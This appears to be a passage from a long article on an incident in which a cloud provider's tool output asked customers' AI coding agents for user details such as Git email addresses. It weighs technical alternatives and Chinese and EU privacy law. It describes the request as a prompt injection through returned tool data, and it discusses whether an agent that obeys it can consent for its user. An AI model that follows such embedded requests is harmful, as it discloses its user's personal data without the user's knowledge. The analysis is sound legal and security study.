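When Alibaba Cloud finds that a key has become public, it automatically blocks a list of high-risk operations for that key, and the client gets a one-line error message that the key may have leaked. The company tells customers how to restore access by replacing the key, and whom to contact if they think the block is a mistake. As far as the published accounts show, the returned prompt contained neither piece of information. The blocked operations include creating and deleting servers but not listing them, so an intruder could still list servers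 after the block.

#### Asking the owner

When Alibaba Cloud finds a leaked key that still works, it can alert the account owner by text message, email and phone call. Customers can also switch on an alert for unusually frequent use of a key. This alert runs every 15 minutes and checks the previous 30 minutes, which would have been too slow for the attack Brucato and Clark describe. A separate feature compares current activity with an account's history, but Alibaba Cloud says the feature analyses only "write events", meaning calls that change something. It would not detect a burst of read-only queries like the developer's.

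A provider that can't wait for an answer could suspend the key, send a plain error and ask the user to sign in. The `aliyun` tool already supports this by opening a browser page where, as Alibaba Cloud describes it, an administrator signs in and gives consent. A thief who has only the key would normally be unable to complete this step. But the holder of a key with broad permissions may be able to create a login, so the provider would have to require one that existed before the suspicious calls, preferably with a code from the owner's phone.

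This would stop agents that run unattended, which would annoy customers whose nightly jobs failed. But they would know why the jobs failed, and the provider would learn only what it needed.

#### Attestation in the strict sense

Alibaba Cloud already supports cryptographic attestation on some of its servers. Its *One-Click Build of OpenClaw Confidential AI Agent* explains how to run an agent on servers with Intel TDX. This processor feature encrypts a program's memory and supports remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check what software is running.

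This makes lying about the software much harder. It doesn't show what the user intends, because an intruder can run the same unmodified agent as everyone else and give it a different task. It also requires hardware that many customers' own computers lack.

#### Signed agent identities

The `aliyun` tool's AI Mode lets an agent declare itself, but a user can alter or remove the declaration. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would add a signature to such declarations. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

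1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The server fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the server can apply its rules to that web address, for example by limiting its rate of requests or blocking it.

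A server that receives an unsigned request can use a standard field in its reply to ask for a signature. Ordinary software can handle this field, so the server doesn't have to rely on a language model following instructions.

According to Meunier and Major, a signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An eavesdropper may be able to reuse a signature until it expires, and the draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Abusers can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is meant for honest clients that want servers to recognise them, and a server learns nothing about a client from a missing signature.

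The draft also advises against keys that belong to a particular person, because websites could use them for tracking. It recommends keys that represent a company or a role. Alibaba Cloud instead requested a login name and a Git email address, which can identify an individual.

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. The current text is a September 2026 working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft's authors work at Cloudflare and Google. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, gives 30 April 2026 as the working group's target for submitting its specifications for approval, so the work appears to be late. The blog also reports that Cloudflare already checks these signatures for the websites it protects.

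A cloud provider would gain less from this than an ordinary website would. The protocol is designed for a client and a server with no earlier relationship, but Alibaba Cloud already receives a signature that identifies a paying account. A second signature could identify the agent's maker, which would help if one company's agents were causing trouble across many accounts. This would be awkward for a coding agent on a developer's Mac, because the `aliyun` tool sends the request and the agent's maker may never see it. The maker would have to either put a signing key on each user's computer, where an abuser could copy it, or sign every request through its own servers.

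## Was the company allowed to ask for this data?

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public sign of a regulator's investigation, a formal complaint or a legal analysis of the incident. It happened only a few days ago, so this doesn't show that regulators saw nothing wrong. Only a regulator or a court can decide whether Alibaba Cloud broke a rule, but the published facts already show which parts of its position look strong or weak.

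The most relevant law is China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. It regulates the "handling" of personal information, which includes collecting, storing and using it. For a serious violation, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover.

### Which items are personal information

Article 4 of the law defines personal information as recorded information related to an identified or identifiable person, excluding anonymised information. The Git email address is the clearest example among the details Alibaba Cloud requested. A login name qualifies if it identifies a particular person. GB/T 35273, a Chinese national standard on personal information security, lists IP addresses as personal information, although a rented server's address may not relate to a particular person.

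The definition covers anything "related to" an identifiable person, so the other items could be included too. Even the name of an AI model could qualify, because it would have arrived in the same message as an email address.

An agent's operating instructions usually concern a business, so this law mostly doesn't protect them. They may be trade secrets, which China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids anyone to obtain by fraud, electronic intrusion or other improper means. The owner would have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the instructions secret, which could be difficult if its agent sends them to any server that requests them.

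### Notice, necessity and good faith

Under Article 17, before a company handles people's information, it must tell them its name and contact details, what it will collect, why and how it will use the information, and how long it will keep it. The notice must be prominent, easy to understand, truthful and complete. Alibaba Cloud made its request in English, in tool output that the customer might never have read, and gave as its reason that an "analysis proxy" required the details. The company explained its security purpose on Weibo only after the developer had exposed the prompt.

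Alibaba Cloud could reply that an attacker who was warned about the question would have prepared a false answer. Article 18 allows only narrow exceptions, however. A company can skip the notice if a law or administrative regulation requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or property, it can give the notice afterwards. An intruder running up charges with a stolen key might count as an emergency, but a general wish to study suspicious callers probably wouldn't.

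Article 6 limits collection to the minimum needed for a clear and reasonable purpose, and requires the method that affects people's rights least. The agent's name and model are plausibly relevant to detecting automated abuse. The Git email address is harder to justify, since Alibaba Cloud could already contact the account's owner. Alibaba Cloud also identifies agents by an AI Mode label, which contains no personal details. An abuser can remove that label, but inventing an email address is also possible.

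Article 5 requires good faith and forbids handling personal information by misleading, defrauding or coercing people. How it applies here depends on whether the analysis proxy existed and whether an agent that answered would have received its list of servers. The company hasn't disclosed either.

The company might argue that only software read the text, and that the law protects people, not programs, from being misled. That argument seems weak when the program has access to a person's data and hands it over because of a false statement. The company also could not easily claim that it didn't know how the text would affect an agent, since Alibaba Cloud promotes a security product against prompt injection on its blog.

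Under Article 16, a company can't refuse service to people because they withhold consent, unless the service needs the information. The word "requires" in the prompt suggests that customers had to provide a Git email address to get their list of servers, which might breach this rule. Alibaba Cloud's later statement instead describes blocking customers for making too many calls, which would not breach it.

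### A legal basis without consent

Even a company that gives proper notice needs one of the legal bases listed in Article 13. EU law has a general basis for a company's "legitimate interests", but Article 13 doesn't, so Alibaba Cloud needs more than a good reason. The list does include consent and three other bases that might help the company.

A company may handle a person's information if it needs it to perform a contract with that person. This could apply to a freelancer with a personal account, though the developer's queries had worked for an hour without the extra details. It would not normally apply to an employee, because the cloud contract is with the employer.

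The law also allows reasonable use of information that people have made public, which could include a Git email address. But linking that address to a customer account and a current task would create new information that the programmer never published.

The company's best argument is probably that it had a legal duty to act. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to take technical measures against attacks and intrusions, monitor their networks and keep relevant logs for at least six months. A cloud provider that ignored a burst of calls from a possibly stolen key could itself be penalized under this law. Recording the time, address and content of those calls fits this duty well.

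Under the same law, operators must also state why they collect personal information, obtain consent, and not collect information unrelated to their services. The security measures it requires are for protecting the operator's own network. The law doesn't give operators a general power to search the computers of people who connect to that network.

Article 13 covers only handling that is *necessary* for a legal duty, so the argument depends on whether other measures would have been enough. Alibaba Cloud could have slowed the calls, suspended the key or contacted the account's owner. To justify the returned prompt, it would have to show that these measures were failing against abusive agents and that details such as a login name would have helped. The company may have evidence of this, but it hasn't published any.

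### What the customer's contract could permit

Cloud companies' privacy policies commonly allow them to collect device information and logs for security, and such a clause would be an obvious defence here. Alibaba Cloud does not cite one in its reply, as reported by The Hacker News.

A clause about device information could reasonably cover an IP address or the type of computer. Applying it to the address of a private code repository would be a stretch, and applying it to a user's task or an agent's operating instructions would be a bigger one, because those are not facts about a device. The method of collection also matters, because a customer who agrees to let a program report its version number hasn't obviously agreed to let a server direct the customer's own agent to search configuration files.

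Two rules would make it harder for the company to rely on broad wording. Article 14 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to obtain consent again if it changes the purpose or method of handling personal information, or the kinds of information it handles. China's Civil Code requires a company that uses standard terms to draw customers' attention to clauses that seriously affect their interests. If it doesn't, a customer can argue that the clause is not part of the contract.

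The contract binds whoever opened the account. If an employer opened it, the employee whose email address the prompt requested may never have seen the terms.

### Can an agent consent for its user?

If an agent had obeyed the returned prompt and sent its user's Git email address without asking, Alibaba Cloud could argue that the user had agreed to this by choosing to use an agent. The user gave the agent access to the computer, decided which commands it could run without approval, and connected it to the company's servers. The server sent a readable request, and the agent could have refused it.

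The company already has to treat an agent's commands as if they came from its user. If an agent rents ten servers, the customer normally has to pay for them, and cloud services could hardly operate if customers could disown whatever their software did. Holding customers to an agent's purchases but not to its disclosures may seem inconsistent. Chinese contract law also has a doctrine of apparent authority, which can bind someone to the acts of an unauthorised representative if the other side had good reason to believe the representative was authorised. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the doctrine doesn't apply directly, but a court might reason by analogy.

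The opposing argument is that users had not validly consented. Article 14 requires consent to be voluntary, explicit and given with full knowledge, and a user who never saw the request could not have met that standard. Permission to list servers also doesn't cover disclosing an email address, even if the agent is able to do both.

Security engineers draw the same distinction. *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions*, by alokrm, says that an instruction in a customer's message doesn't give the support assistant reading it permission to send email. This is software design advice, not a legal rule, but it shows that a careful developer wouldn't treat the agent's compliance with a request as the user's decision.

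Apparent authority would be an awkward argument for Alibaba Cloud in any case, because it sent the prompt when it suspected that the caller was abusive. If it thought an intruder might be using the customer's key, it had little reason to believe the agent spoke for the customer. It also wrote the text that would have caused the disclosure. A shop can usually rely on an order from a customer's assistant, but its position is much weaker if it persuaded the assistant to hand over the customer's private information.

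The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, offers a possible compromise. It normally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system. But the other party can't rely on an action if it knew or should have known that this person could not reasonably have expected it. Under that test, a customer could be bound by an agent's order for servers but not by its answer to a hidden request for a Git email address. The model law is a template for national legislation, and it deals with contracts, not consent to the use of personal information.

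Under current Chinese law, the argument that the user didn't consent looks stronger. Rules that attribute an agent's actions to its user mostly determine who bears the loss from a mistake, and they don't establish that the user knew about the disclosure. The answer could be different if the user had seen and approved a clear request, or had deliberately set the agent to answer identity checks from Alibaba Cloud. The law dates from 2021 and doesn't mention AI agents, so a court would have some room to decide otherwise.

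Customers who deploy agents may also have duties, since an agent on a company laptop can disclose information about staff and clients. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD (2026), advises organisations to explain in their privacy notices how they use agents to process personal data. Its guidance doesn't apply in mainland China, but its security checklist draws on a guide that the mainland's cybersecurity standards committee published in July. The law firm Reed Smith warns multinational companies that using agents in China may expose them to legal risks.

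### Is an unanswered request collection?

In the only known case, the developer supplied none of the requested details. GB/T 35273 defines collecting personal information as gaining control of it. The standard is voluntary, but its definition matches the ordinary meaning of "collect". By that definition, Alibaba Cloud didn't collect the developer's Git email address or his task, although its servers would have received his IP address as part of the connection.

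He would therefore have difficulty claiming compensation. Article 69 makes a company liable if its handling of personal information causes harm, unless it can prove that it was not at fault. He would first have to show that the company handled his personal information and that this harmed him.

Regulators might be able to act even if no agent answered. Under Article 64, they can summon a company's managers or order an audit if they find a relatively large risk in how the company handles personal information. A system that automatically asks customers' agents for such information could pose that risk before anyone answers. Article 17 also requires notice before collection, so a regulator could examine whether Alibaba Cloud had a lawful process ready for the answers it sought.

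This distinction matters only if no agent complied. If another customer's agent did, Alibaba Cloud collected information, and the rules on notice, necessity and legal basis apply in full.

### China's AI safety framework

Less than three months before the incident, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which covers AI agents in some detail. The risks it lists for agents include excessive permissions, outside interference that diverts an agent from its goal, and contamination of the data that tools return. The returned prompt resembles the last two. The framework doesn't limit contamination to particular sources, so the entry could cover text from the service's own provider.

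The framework's entry on injection attacks is a poorer match. It describes attackers who insert malicious instructions to make a model bypass its safety guardrails and produce illegal information, and Alibaba Cloud wasn't seeking illegal output. A separate entry covers the risk that companies break the rules on collecting personal information while providing a service or interacting with users, and the risk that manipulative interactions cause leaks.

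Alibaba Cloud could cite the framework too. TC260 also lists the overloading of services that agents call, and warns that security systems based on fixed rules may fail against AI-assisted attacks. It considers agents that start attacking a system on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. This supports the company's view that cloud providers need better ways to recognise harmful agents, but not its choice of method.

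According to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, the framework is not mandatory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He was speaking in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview about the new version. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) (roughly "AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that TC260 prepared the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Cyberspace Administration also coordinates enforcement of the Personal Information Protection Law, so the framework could influence how officials judge a case like this one.

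### Customers in the European Union

Alibaba Cloud also sells its services in Europe, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could apply if the company had sent the prompt to a customer there. No customer outside China has publicly reported receiving it.

The company would have an argument under the GDPR that it doesn't have under Chinese law. Article 6 lets a company process personal data for its legitimate interests. Recital 49, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, counts network security among them, including preventing unauthorised access and stopping attacks that overload a service. However, the recital covers only processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the rights of the person concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Alibaba Cloud would have to explain why it needed a Git email address, and Article 13 would normally require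 it to inform the person when it collected the data.

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, may be a bigger obstacle. It generally requires consent before a company accesses information stored on a user's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user requested or for transmitting a communication. It has no general exception for a company's legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, interprets "access" to include sending a device instructions that make it return information. A text that led an agent to read and send a Git setting could well count as access.
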